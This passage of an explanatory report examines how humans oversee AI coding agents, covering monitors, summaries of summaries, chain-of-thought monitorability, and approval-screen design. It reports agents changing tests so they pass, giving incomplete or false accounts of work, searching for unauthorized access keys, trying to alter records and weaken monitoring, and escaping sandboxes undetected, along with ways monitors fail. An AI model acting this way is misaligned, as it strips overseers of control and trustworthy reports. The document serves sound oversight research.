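GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly every session, so its warnings would hardly reduce what an overseer has to read. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed almost half of the sessions that contained a decision worth raising. If one session in 20 contained such a decision, only about 15% of GLM-5.3's warnings would be right.

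The filter in the earlier hour-long example was much better than this, placing 90% of the harmful actions among the 40 it picked. When the agent's summaries revealed nothing, reading those 40 caught 63% of the harm. It would have caught only 38% if the filter had placed 54% of the harmful actions there. This comparison is rough because GLM-5.3's rates are for whole sessions, not single actions.

How much a model flags also depends on its instructions. OpenAI found that developers could get a model reviewing code to report only the most certain and serious problems, or as many problems as possible. Instructions that reduced false alarms also led the model to miss more bugs.

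Sun and colleagues also tried their method in Codex on five research tasks. In one, the agent reported that a connection to an outside service had passed all four checks, but the checks had reused a saved response instead of making a live request. With the new review step, the agent inspected the records and told the user that the live connection was still untested. The agent was reviewing its own work, so the improvement came from having to inspect the records before reporting, not from a second model. The researchers ran each task only once with the review step and once without it, so the results are only illustrative.

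### Summaries of summaries

Some problems don't appear in any single action or even a single session. If a user asks an agent to click a button on a website, the agent may be testing the site or helping to defraud advertisers, and a reviewer may need to see many such requests to tell which. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic approached this problem after giving its models control of a computer in October 2024. The method, which they call early research, summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, so that human reviewers can look for patterns without reading everything.

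*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) provides outside support for the method. It reports that the method made models more accurate at monitoring agents for harmful behavior, especially the newer of two Claude models. But the monitors' success rates on computer tasks were typically between 65% and 85%, which the researchers considered too low for a safeguard that works alone.

Each layer of summary can also lose detail. If the first summary describes an action as "clicked a button on a website" and omits the address, nobody reading the second summary can find out that hundreds of users clicked the same advertisement. March and Simon described this loss in large organizations and called it uncertainty absorption. Reviewers can recover the detail only if each summary links back to the original record.

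### How independent is the second model?

A second model didn't choose the agent's actions, but it may still make the same mistakes as the agent. Two models that each let through 17% of dangerous actions would together let through about 3% if their errors were unrelated, but 17% if they always missed the same ones. None of these studies measured how often an agent and its checker make the same mistake.

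Even people and models tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the automatic check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of them, but they refused six. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognize as dangerous.

Models from the same developer may have more in common, because they may share training data and methods. Anthropic's checker and the agent it watches are both Claude models. The lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study also belonged to the same family as most of the agents it judged, and the researchers note that other work has found models favoring their own output. They planned to repeat the test with an unrelated model but didn't, so it's unclear whether the shared family explains the leniency. Strictness also varies between unrelated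 models. When Sun and colleagues had two models grade the same answers, one scored them about 0.1 lower than the other did on naming the right decision.

Choosing a model from another company doesn't help if both models lack the same information. In the test with hidden file deletions, an OpenAI model checked commands run by a Chinese model, but most of the harm still got through because the checking model couldn't see what the commands did.

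An agent can also affect what its checker counts as permission. Agents often delegate part of a job to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent's log shows the first agent's instruction where the user's request would normally be, so an action the user never wanted looks authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction before the subagent receives it, then reviews the subagent's actions before its results go back to the first agent.

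A checker can be misled by what it reads, so giving it more to read gives an attacker more opportunities. FaithDetector and the models in AgentMonBench read tool results, which Anthropic withholds from its checker for this reason. Restricting what a checker reads doesn't make it immune, though. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher reported an attack in August 2026 that got past auto mode in three of five attempts.

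The overseer also has to decide how far to trust the second model's account. A warning is fairly easy to check if it comes with evidence. FaithDetector quotes the relevant records, so an overseer can open the code and see the "Load more" button. But when the model raises no warning, the overseer has no quoted records to start from. According to Yang and colleagues' figures, about 3% of the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag were unfaithful. An overseer who checked 20 unflagged claims at random would have only about an even chance of finding an unfaithful one.

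## When is the agent's own account worth having?

An action log records what an agent did, but often not why. Suppose an agent is working on a billing program, and a test fails because the program returns 14 where the test expects 12. The agent changes the test to expect 14. This is a good repair if prices went up last month and nobody updated the test, but it hides a bug if the agent couldn't find the fault and just wanted the test to pass. The diff is identical in both cases. If the agent wrote "I can't find the error, so I'll change the expected value" while it worked, an overseer who read that would know it was the second case.

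An agent's reason for an action matters less when the action goes beyond what the user allowed. In one incident that Anthropic recorded, an agent prepared a command to post a script on an outside website so it could share the script for debugging. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access keys. Both agents were trying to get the job done, but an overseer could refuse both actions without knowing that. The agent's account is more useful for actions that the user generally permits but an agent can misuse, such as editing tests.

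### An overseer who knows less than the agent

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the general problem *informed oversight*. An overseer has to judge an action, but the agent may know more about the action's effects. The overseer may lack some of the agent's information, or may have all of it but understand it less well. For example, someone who asks for an original painting but can't recognize plagiarism will rate a copy the same as an original, so an agent trained on those ratings has no incentive to avoid copying.

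One possible remedy is to show the overseer the agent's thinking along with the action. According to the reference entry *informed oversight*, the overseer could then use everything the agent knows, but would have to understand something about how that particular agent thinks.

Christiano also considered training an agent to explain its actions, with a score that adds the overseer's rating of the action to a measure of how informative the explanation was. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose an honest explanation of the edited test adds three points for being informative but lowers the rating by five. The agent then scores two points higher by being vague. The designers could give more weight to the explanation, but they would have to know in advance how much an honest one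 might lower the rating.

### The diamond that isn't there

Raw observation can also fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses a series whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some actions would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering, because it has to account for it to predict the picture, but people watching the footage can't tell that it happened.

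They could ask. ARC considers training a *reporter*, a component that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The trainers reward the answers that they believe are right. The difficulty is that a reporter could learn to pass on what the model knows, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage:

| Situation | Reporter that passes on what the model knows | Reporter that predicts a person's conclusion |
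|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera working | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | "No" | "No" |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows a diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The trainers know the right answer only in the first two rows, where the reporters agree. More time or better tools would let the trainers check more cases, but a reporter could then learn to predict what they would conclude with that help, and it would still be wrong about whatever they couldn't detect. ARC proposed many possible approaches and described its main contribution as those ideas and a more precise account of the difficulty.

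The diamond example is a thought experiment, and an action log is usually harder to fake than camera footage. But an agent that can rewrite a test can make it pass, and the log will accurately record the passing result.

### Reasoning, reports and answers

An agent may explain its work in the reasoning it writes along the way, in a report to the overseer, or in answers to the overseer's questions. How much the overseer can trust each account depends partly on what the agent was rewarded for in training and on whether it expects someone to read the account.

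A model writes its reasoning, or *chain of thought*, to work out what to do next, so the reasoning may include a plan that the model wouldn't put in a message to the user. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives overseers a chance to spot an intent to misbehave, although they would still miss some misbehavior. They also warned that this opportunity might be fragile. If training punishes a model for writing "I'll change the test", the model might stop writing the sentence but still change tests.

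OpenAI once accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the models substantially harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this conclusion. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added.

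Developers commonly train models on ratings of their messages to users, so admitting a failure in a report to the overseer may lower the model's reward. The same pressure applies when the agent answers the overseer's questions, but then the overseer chooses the topic. An agent can leave a failed test out of its report without saying anything false. If the overseer asks about that test, the agent has to admit the failure, avoid the question, or make a false statement that the overseer could catch by checking the log.

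The differences aren't absolute. The same model writes all three, so habits it learns from having its reports graded might spread to its reasoning. Users of commercial agents mostly see another model's summary of the reasoning, so they also depend on that summary being faithful.

### What a monitor can learn from reasoning

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors that read only an agent's actions with monitors that also read its reasoning. In these tests, an agent could have a hidden side task besides its main one. Monitors that read the reasoning did better when the agent mentioned the side task in its reasoning but its tool calls gave no sign of it. The researchers still used actions alone in their main tests, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the agent is doing.

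Research described by Brodsky (2026) in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* suggests that monitoring can also fail when the agent's reasoning is the main clue.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why an overseer should give more weight to incriminating reasoning than to innocent reasoning. Suppose one action in 100 is harmful. The agent's reasoning contains something incriminating for 40% of the harmful actions and, through clumsy wording, for 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 400 harmful ones and 99 harmless ones would have incriminating reasoning, so about 80% of the actions with such reasoning are harmful. When the reasoning looks innocent, the chance that the action is harmful falls only from 1% to about 0.6%.

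Now suppose a newer model reveals only 10% of its harmful actions this way. Half of the alarms are still correct, so each one is still worth investigating. But when the reasoning looks innocent, the chance of harm falls only to 0.9%, which is hardly any reassurance.

### Harder to monitor

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published evidence of this kind of decline. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than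 they expected.

A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. AISI therefore measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was an estimated six minutes. Deleting a colleague's branch takes much less thought than such problems, so an agent could probably do it without writing anything revealing.

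AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

Models also sometimes respond to the possibility that someone is reading their reasoning. During a test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

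Reviewing only an agent's actions can also miss misbehavior. AISI asked models to escape a sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model whose developer AISI didn't name. These figures reflect the models' ability to escape undetected more than their inclination to try. Mythos 5.2 was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the test runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64% of its total. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

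The developers' own findings agree with AISI's. OpenAI had earlier described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. But its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged a similar decline for Gemini 4 Argon. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist was among the researchers who asked developers, in a 2025 paper on monitorability, to report such changes.

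OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains, and so could training on text written by other models. OpenAI considers these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

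None of this means that models misbehave more often. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that they may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

An agent's reasoning is still useful to overseers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. The reasoning was therefore informative even when the records were at risk.

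People disagree about how long this will last. *astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, reasoning very probably won't be able to do the job OpenAI now relies on it for. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for AISI and, in *Loss of Oversight*, expected many of the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened. Speaking only for himself, Taylor called the oversight available at the time "pretty decent".

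OpenAI doesn't rely on reasoning alone to monitor its internal agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, including probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, and another agent that investigates.

### Why did Anthropic's checker do better without the prose?

Anthropic's automatic checker for Claude Code did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. This seems to conflict with the evidence that reasoning helps a monitor, but the tests differed in almost every respect:

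| | Anthropic's checker | Monitor for hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the user authorize this action? | Is the agent pursuing a hidden task? |
| Text added to the actions | The agent's messages and the tool results | The agent's reasoning |
| Test cases | 52 real actions by overeager agents | Test runs in which an agent could have a side task |
| Effect | Worse performance | Better detection when only the reasoning revealed the task |

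The value of the agent's account probably depends most on what the monitor is trying to find out. Under Anthropic's rules, whatever the agent decides for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and a user's "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction to go ahead. The evidence of permission is therefore in the user's messages, and the agent can't add to it by explaining why the action seemed sensible. But a monitor checking for a hidden aim needs evidence about the agent, and the agent's reasoning may contain some.

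The test cases also support this. Anthropic notes that overeager agents show no hostile reasoning because they are sincerely trying to help, so their text would contain few confessions and many plausible excuses. By contrast, an agent with a hidden task may write something it has no innocent reason to write.

This explanation is conjecture, because nobody ran both checkers on the same cases. A proper test would include both overeager agents and agents with a hidden task. It would give each checker the actions alone, then add the messages, reasoning and tool results one at a time.

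Anthropic regards the methods as complementary. Its checker can block a harmful action even if the agent conceals its reasons, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch bad intent behind a harmless-looking action. If the conjecture is right, an overseer could use the agent's reasoning to flag an action, but never to clear a flagged one. For example, an overseer has good grounds to stop an agent that writes "the user wouldn't want this", but if it writes "the user already approved this", the overseer can check that claim in the user's own messages.

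### Asking the agent

When Xu and colleagues questioned coding agents about their work, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, including many about things their reports had left out. The researchers questioned a separate copy of the agent at each stage so that the questions didn't affect the work.

However, a model had written those questions from the full record of the work, and someone who had read only the reports wouldn't have known to ask most of them. As Xu and colleagues write, a supervisor "cannot investigate a failure they were never told occurred." In the Django case described earlier, an overseer would need to know that a password change could cause a server error before asking when it does.

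The gaps also built up over time. After the first of the four stages, the reports were missing an average of 9.4 of the facts the researchers had extracted. After the last stage they were missing 22.3, including 18.9 from earlier stages. Later reports mostly didn't fill in what earlier ones had omitted, so an overseer who waits until the end has more to ask about and fewer clues about what to ask.

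Some useful questions require no knowledge of what happened:

- What did you try that failed?
- What did you change that I didn't ask you to change?
- Which parts of your report did you not test?

The 93.6% doesn't show how well agents would answer open questions like these, because the researchers asked about particular facts.

The score also doesn't show that agents will be honest when they have something to hide. The researchers could check every answer against a record, and the agents had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. When nobody can check the answers, the problem of the diamond returns, because an agent trained to satisfy people may tell them what they expect to hear. An agent can also be wrong without any such motive, as Replit's was when it told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't recover his database.

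An agent's account of its motives is particularly hard to check. Claude said it had inferred permission to create Michael and Roesner's email draft. That may have been true, or the model may have put together a plausible explanation afterwards.

An overseer therefore learns more by asking for evidence than by asking for reassurance. In the branch example, the agent can answer "Are you sure those branches were old?" with a simple yes. But to answer "Which command showed you when each branch last changed?", it has to point to a line in the log, and that session's log had no such line.

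## What should an approval screen show?

An overseer at an approval gate usually has a few seconds and no time to question the agent, so the evidence has to be on the screen already. Designers have proposed seven main kinds of display:

| Display | What it reveals | What it costs to read | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact command | What the computer will run | Seconds, or many minutes if the command starts a script | It may not name its targets, and many readers can't interpret it |
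| Diff | Every line the agent changed in a file | More with every added line | It shows nothing that happens outside the files |
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A minute or two per task | The agent can depart from it later |
| Preview or dry run | The targets and some of the effects | Seconds for a short list | It leaves out effects its designer didn't think of, and it goes out of date |
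| Agent's description | What the agent believes it is doing | Seconds | It repeats the agent's mistakes |
| Independent summary | How a second model or a program reads the same action | Seconds | The second reader can misread the action or lack the same facts as the agent |
| Summary linked to the log | The agent's claims, with the evidence for each | Seconds, plus the time to open the links | An omission has no link, and a link may not prove the claim |

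Users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but a plan comes too early to show which branches a command will delete. The other displays can appear at the moment of the action.

### The command and its effects

Cloudscape Design System recommends showing the exact command. Commands under about 40 characters go in the dialog title, and longer ones go in a block underneath, with a short explanation of what the command does. The guidance doesn't specify who should write the explanation, which matters because an agent's own explanation may not match the command.

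The command is better evidence than the label, but it often doesn't show the consequences. In one of Cloudscape's examples, an agent asks to release a new version of a shop's checkout service. The dialog includes two facts that a reader probably couldn't learn from a command: customers will move to the new version over about ten minutes, and the user can return to the old one for 24 hours.

A program can find such facts in three ways. Some tools offer a dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it. Git, for example, can list the branches that a delete command would remove. The program can also query the live system, for example to find out who last changed each branch. Or it can rehearse the command in isolation, as Caper did. For the branch deletion, the program would need both a dry run and a query, because the dry run would list the branches' names but not whose work they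 held.

For some irreversible actions, Cloudscape recommends making the user type a confirmation before the "Allow" button works. It also warns against ever preselecting the approve button for a risky action. Both measures prevent accidental clicks, but they don't ensure that the user understands the action. Someone can type a database's name without checking which services depend on it.

### Reviewers miss more in a long diff

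A diff is complete and the agent can't slant it, but reviewers find a smaller share of the defects when there is more to read. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, nearly all professional developers, review one small code change and two large ones. The researchers had planted most of the defects.

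| | Small change | First large change | Second large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 233 | 490 |
| Defects | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Share of defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 27 minutes | 24 minutes |

Participants saw the two large changes in varying order, so "first" and "second" are only labels. The 490-line change had nearly 16 times as many lines as the small one, but participants spent less than three times as much time on it.

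Because the small change might simply have had easier defects, Baum and colleagues also compared one type of mistake, in which a programmer passes two values in the wrong order. Participants caught it 76% of the time in the small change, but caught a similar mistake only 36% of the time in the 490-line change when that was the first large one they reviewed. The small change always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the gap, though people caught this type of mistake about as often in their second large review as in their first. The experiment can't show whether participants were overwhelmed or just put in less effort per line. Another 37 people dropped out during the large reviews, so those who remained may have been more patient than most.

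Where a file appears in the diff can also affect whether reviewers find its defects. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change of five short files with two planted defects. One was a condition that overlooked customers at a certain membership level. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. Position had no clear effect on whether people found the other defect, a missing line that made British orders cost too much to ship. Most participants thought position had made no difference to them.

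GitHub and similar sites list files alphabetically, so a dangerous change may come last just because of its filename. An approval screen could list the riskiest files first, provided the agent doesn't choose the order.

Data from real projects broadly support the idea that reviewers pay less attention to each file as a change grows. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file lowered the odds of a reviewer commenting on any given file by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. A comment doesn't show that a file is safe, though, because the files that later needed bug fixes had received slightly more comments than the others.

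Smaller changes weren't always safer. Rahman and colleagues looked at files that programmers changed again soon after a pull request, and counted how often the later change was a bug fix. The share was over 60% for pull requests with two or three files, about 35% for those with ten, and over 59% for those with more than 20. The researchers suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context. These are correlations, and small changes may differ from large ones in other ways, so the results don't show that pull requests should aim for ten files.

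Many teams limit reviewers to 200 to 400 lines at a time. This rule comes from a 2006 study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, summarized in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. But the company that sold Cisco its review software ran the study, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so some of the longer changes may have had fewer to find. The controlled experiment by Baum and colleagues is better evidence for the same conclusion.

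Splitting a large change into parts may not help reviewers catch more defects. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), an experiment with 28 developers, people who reviewed a change in separate, coherent parts reported fewer false problems but found no more of the real defects.

Many agent-written diffs get no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and people visibly took part in reviewing 16%. The true share reviewed by people is probably higher, since someone may have read a diff without leaving a comment. Reviewers also merge large agent-written changes less often than small ones, according to research summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). They may find more problems in large changes, or they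 may not want to read them.

### What a diff can't show

Even a perfect reader of diffs can't see what a change will do to a live system. Suppose an agent adds this line to a file of database instructions:

```
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone_old;
```

The diff shows one new line in one file. A programmer can tell that the line deletes a column of old phone numbers, but not how many customers have a number there, whether another service still uses the column, or whether anyone has a backup. There is no diff at all when the agent types the same instruction directly into the database, sends an email, makes a payment or changes who can open a shared folder.

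Reviewers often get some of this context from notes the author writes beside the code. In the Cisco reviews that had such notes, about 15% of the total, reviewers found hardly any defects. AgileConnection gives two possible reasons. Authors may have found their own mistakes while explaining the code, or reviewers may have checked only whether the code matched the notes. The company examined 300 of these reviews and favored the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code.

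It's unclear whether the same would happen with an agent's notes. An agent that has to explain each change might also catch some of its own mistakes. But it can write fluent notes for every line without checking its work, so the notes aren't evidence that it did.

### Linking claims to the log

A screen can make the agent's description easier to check by linking each claim to an entry in the action log. How well this works depends on the type of claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the 20,641 claims in their sessions into three types:

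| Type of claim | Share | Example | What the link should open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 62.7% | "Pushed changes to remote" | The command that did it |
| Outcome | 32.0% | "All tests pass" | The check that confirmed it, with its result |
| Non-action | 5.3% | "I did not modify the config" | A search of the whole log for changes to that file |

Claims about actions are the easiest to link to log entries. In one session, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log contained no push command. A program looking for a matching entry would have found none, and the screen could have marked the claim as unsupported.

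When an agent claims an outcome, like "the bug is fixed", the approval screen has to link the claim to a check of that outcome, such as a test that failed before the edit and passed after it. A link to the edit shows only that the agent changed something. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome claim for which the log contains no such check.

The order of events also matters. An agent might run the tests, see them pass, and then edit one more file. "All tests pass" would link to a real test run, but that run would not have tested the final version. A program can catch this by comparing the time of the test with the time of the last edit.

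Judging whether the check was adequate is harder to automate. A link to the startup test for the OpenCode plugin would have looked convincing, and the reviewer would have had to open it to notice that the test used a stand-in for OpenCode's services.

Links do nothing for omissions, so the screen should also list every irreversible action in the log that no claim mentions.

### What the overseer approves must be what runs

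An accurate screen is worth little if the computer then runs something else. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) sets four conditions for a trustworthy approval:

1. A trusted program describes the action to the user, working from the action itself and not from the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as connections to the network, access to passwords, permanent deletion and changes outside the project.
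3. The agent can't alter what the user sees or answer on the user's behalf.
4. No other action can run under that approval.

No program can fully interpret every command, so Weng relaxes the second condition. If the program can't interpret an action, it has to mark the action as uninspectable instead of presenting it as safe.

Weng built a prototype of the parts that interpret a command and match it to its approval, then tested it on two public collections. One lists ways to misuse ordinary computer tools, and the other lists typical, legitimate uses. The percentages for named dangers follow from the published counts and rates:

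| | Misuses (1,330 commands) | Ordinary uses (28,798 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marks the command as uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the misuses and 96% of the ordinary commands, so an overseer would learn nothing from the mere appearance of a prompt. A prompt that names a danger is more useful, since misuses produced one more than three times as often as ordinary commands did, but most misuses produced no such prompt.

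The cause is a list of trusted tools. Most ordinary commands got a prompt because their tool wasn't on the list, and every misuse that passed without a prompt used a listed tool. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more missed misuses. The ordinary commands came from 6,503 different tools, though, so a developer who uses the same 20 every day might see far fewer prompts than this test suggests.

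To meet the fourth condition, the prototype computes a short code, called a *hash*, from the exact action the user approved. Any change to the action produces a different hash, so the program blocks the changed action. It blocked all three substitutions in the test. This shows that the matching works, but Weng assumed the other protections, including that every action passes through the program and that the agent can't reach the screen. Weng also didn't test whether people understand the descriptions.

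Matching the text of a command isn't always enough. For `npm test`, the hash also has to cover the script that the command runs. Similarly, if a colleague creates a branch called "feature-invoices" after the overseer has seen the list of four branches, the approved deletion command will delete all five. The software could avoid this by replacing the pattern with the four names and asking the overseer to approve that version.

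An overseer who clicks "always allow" approves actions that no screen can show, because the agent hasn't proposed them yet. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of security advice from Amazon's cloud business, recommends limiting each lasting permission to a specific command, type of input or resource. Users should also be able to withdraw it. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder during a session.

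### A theft that several people approved

On February 21, 2025, a misleading approval screen led employees of the exchange Bybit to approve what they thought was a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. The result was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft of about $1.5 billion to North Korea.

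Bybit required several employees to sign each transfer, as the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains. The attackers had compromised the software that prepared the transaction, so the signers saw a legitimate transaction on their screens instead of the real one. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they signed without checking the full details on the separate hardware device that holds the keys. Requiring more signatures adds little protection when every signer relies on the same false description.

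Checking the device might not have been easy. People who approve cryptocurrency transactions have often had to sign long strings of code that they can't read, a practice known as *blind signing*. The signers could read the false version of the transaction more easily than the true one.

Ledger's *Clear Signing* describes one response, a readable format for transactions. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, introduced the format in 2023 and handed responsibility for it to the Ethereum Foundation in May 2026. The format never changes the transaction, and the device itself verifies the readable text.

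Someone still has to write that text. According to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*, anyone can submit a description of what a type of transaction does. Independent reviewers can vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides whom to trust. Four Pillars, a research firm, points out that the standard doesn't guarantee safety and that participation is voluntary.

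The same approach could work for common agent actions. A database company could publish a description of what its "delete cluster" request does, and an approval screen could fill in the names. This would be much harder for shell commands, because an agent can combine them in ways that nobody has described.

### Raw logs or a paraphrase?

Official and commercial guidance seems to conflict. AWS recommends giving reviewers what they need "without wading through raw logs": the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences, with the main factors highlighted. It considers showing the proposed action alone a mistake. Weng's first condition, by contrast, effectively says that nobody should approve an agent's paraphrase.

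Weng and AWS both want the screen to show the proposed action and a short, readable description. They disagree about whose words the reviewer should rely on. AWS warns that a model that has read untrusted material can't be the main judge of an action's risk, because an attacker may have influenced it, and recommends fixed rules instead. But the agent has read the same material, and AWS still includes the agent's reasoning in what the reviewer reads. The screen should at least label that reasoning as the agent's own.

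The European Union's AI Act leaves this choice to designers. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. The article doesn't mention commands, diffs or summaries, and most coding agents aren't high-risk systems under the Act.

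These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products.

Singapore published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organizations to decide in advance which actions, such as irreversible ones, need human approval, and to guard against reviewers trusting the agent too readily.

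An approval screen could satisfy the wording of both texts and still show only the agent's description. A reviewer who reads "Deletes old branches" can interpret the sentence correctly and has the power to refuse, but would find no reason on the screen to do so.

### A full screen for a database migration

A *migration* is a change to the structure of a database. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove unused columns from a shop's customer records. The agent copies phone numbers from an old column, `phone_old`, to a new one called `phone`, and then asks to delete the old column from the live database. The details are invented, but existing tools could produce every line of this screen:

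| Line on the screen | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|
| **1.** Delete a column from the live customer database? You can't undo this. | The approval software, using fixed rules |
| **2.** Command: `psql service=shop-live -f drop_phone_old.sql` | The agent. The software copies it exactly from the request |
| **3.** File contents: `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone_old;` | The agent. The software reads the file from the disk |
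| **4.** 38,112 of 1,204,311 customers have a number in `phone_old` but none in `phone` | A program that queries the live database without changing it |
| **5.** The invoice service read this column 212 times in the past 24 hours | The same program, from the database's records of its own use |
| **6.** Rehearsal on last night's copy: finished in 0.2 seconds, no errors | A test program |
| **7.** Last backup: 2 a.m. today. Last successful test of a backup: 19 days ago | The backup system |
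| **8.** The user asked to remove unused columns. This one is still in use, and some of its numbers haven't been copied | A second model, given the user's request and lines 2 to 7 |
| **9.** Agent's description, unverified: "`phone_old` is no longer used. I copied all the numbers to `phone`, and all tests pass." | The agent |
| **10.** "Copied": log entry 31. "All tests pass": log entry 36. "No longer used": no check found | A program that matches claims to the log |

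The reviewer should refuse. Line 4 shows that the deletion would remove 38,112 phone numbers that the agent never copied, and line 5 shows that the invoice service would probably stop working. The reviewer can understand both lines without knowing any database language.

Any of the simpler displays would have hidden this. The command shows only a file name. The diff contains a single line that matches the user's request. The agent's description is wrong about the numbers and the column's use. Even the rehearsal went smoothly, because deleting useful data doesn't cause a database error. It also ran on a copy that no customers were using. On the live system, the deletion might have to wait for a slow query, and other requests would queue behind it.

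The second model doesn't receive the agent's description, so it can't copy it. But if the program behind line 4 had counted the wrong column, the second model would have been wrong too.

If lines 4 and 5 had both shown zero, the reviewer would still have had to open three things before approving:

- **The complete file in line 3.** Here it is one line, but a real migration may have 50, and the screen might show only the first few.
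- **The query behind line 4.** A count of zero is reassuring only if the program counted the right thing.
- **Log entry 31, the copy command.** It shows how the agent copied the numbers. A command that cut off extensions, for example, would leave every customer with a number in `phone`, and the count in line 4 would be zero even though some numbers were incomplete.

The test run in log entry 36 matters less. It used a test database that contained none of these customers, so it couldn't have revealed a missing phone number.

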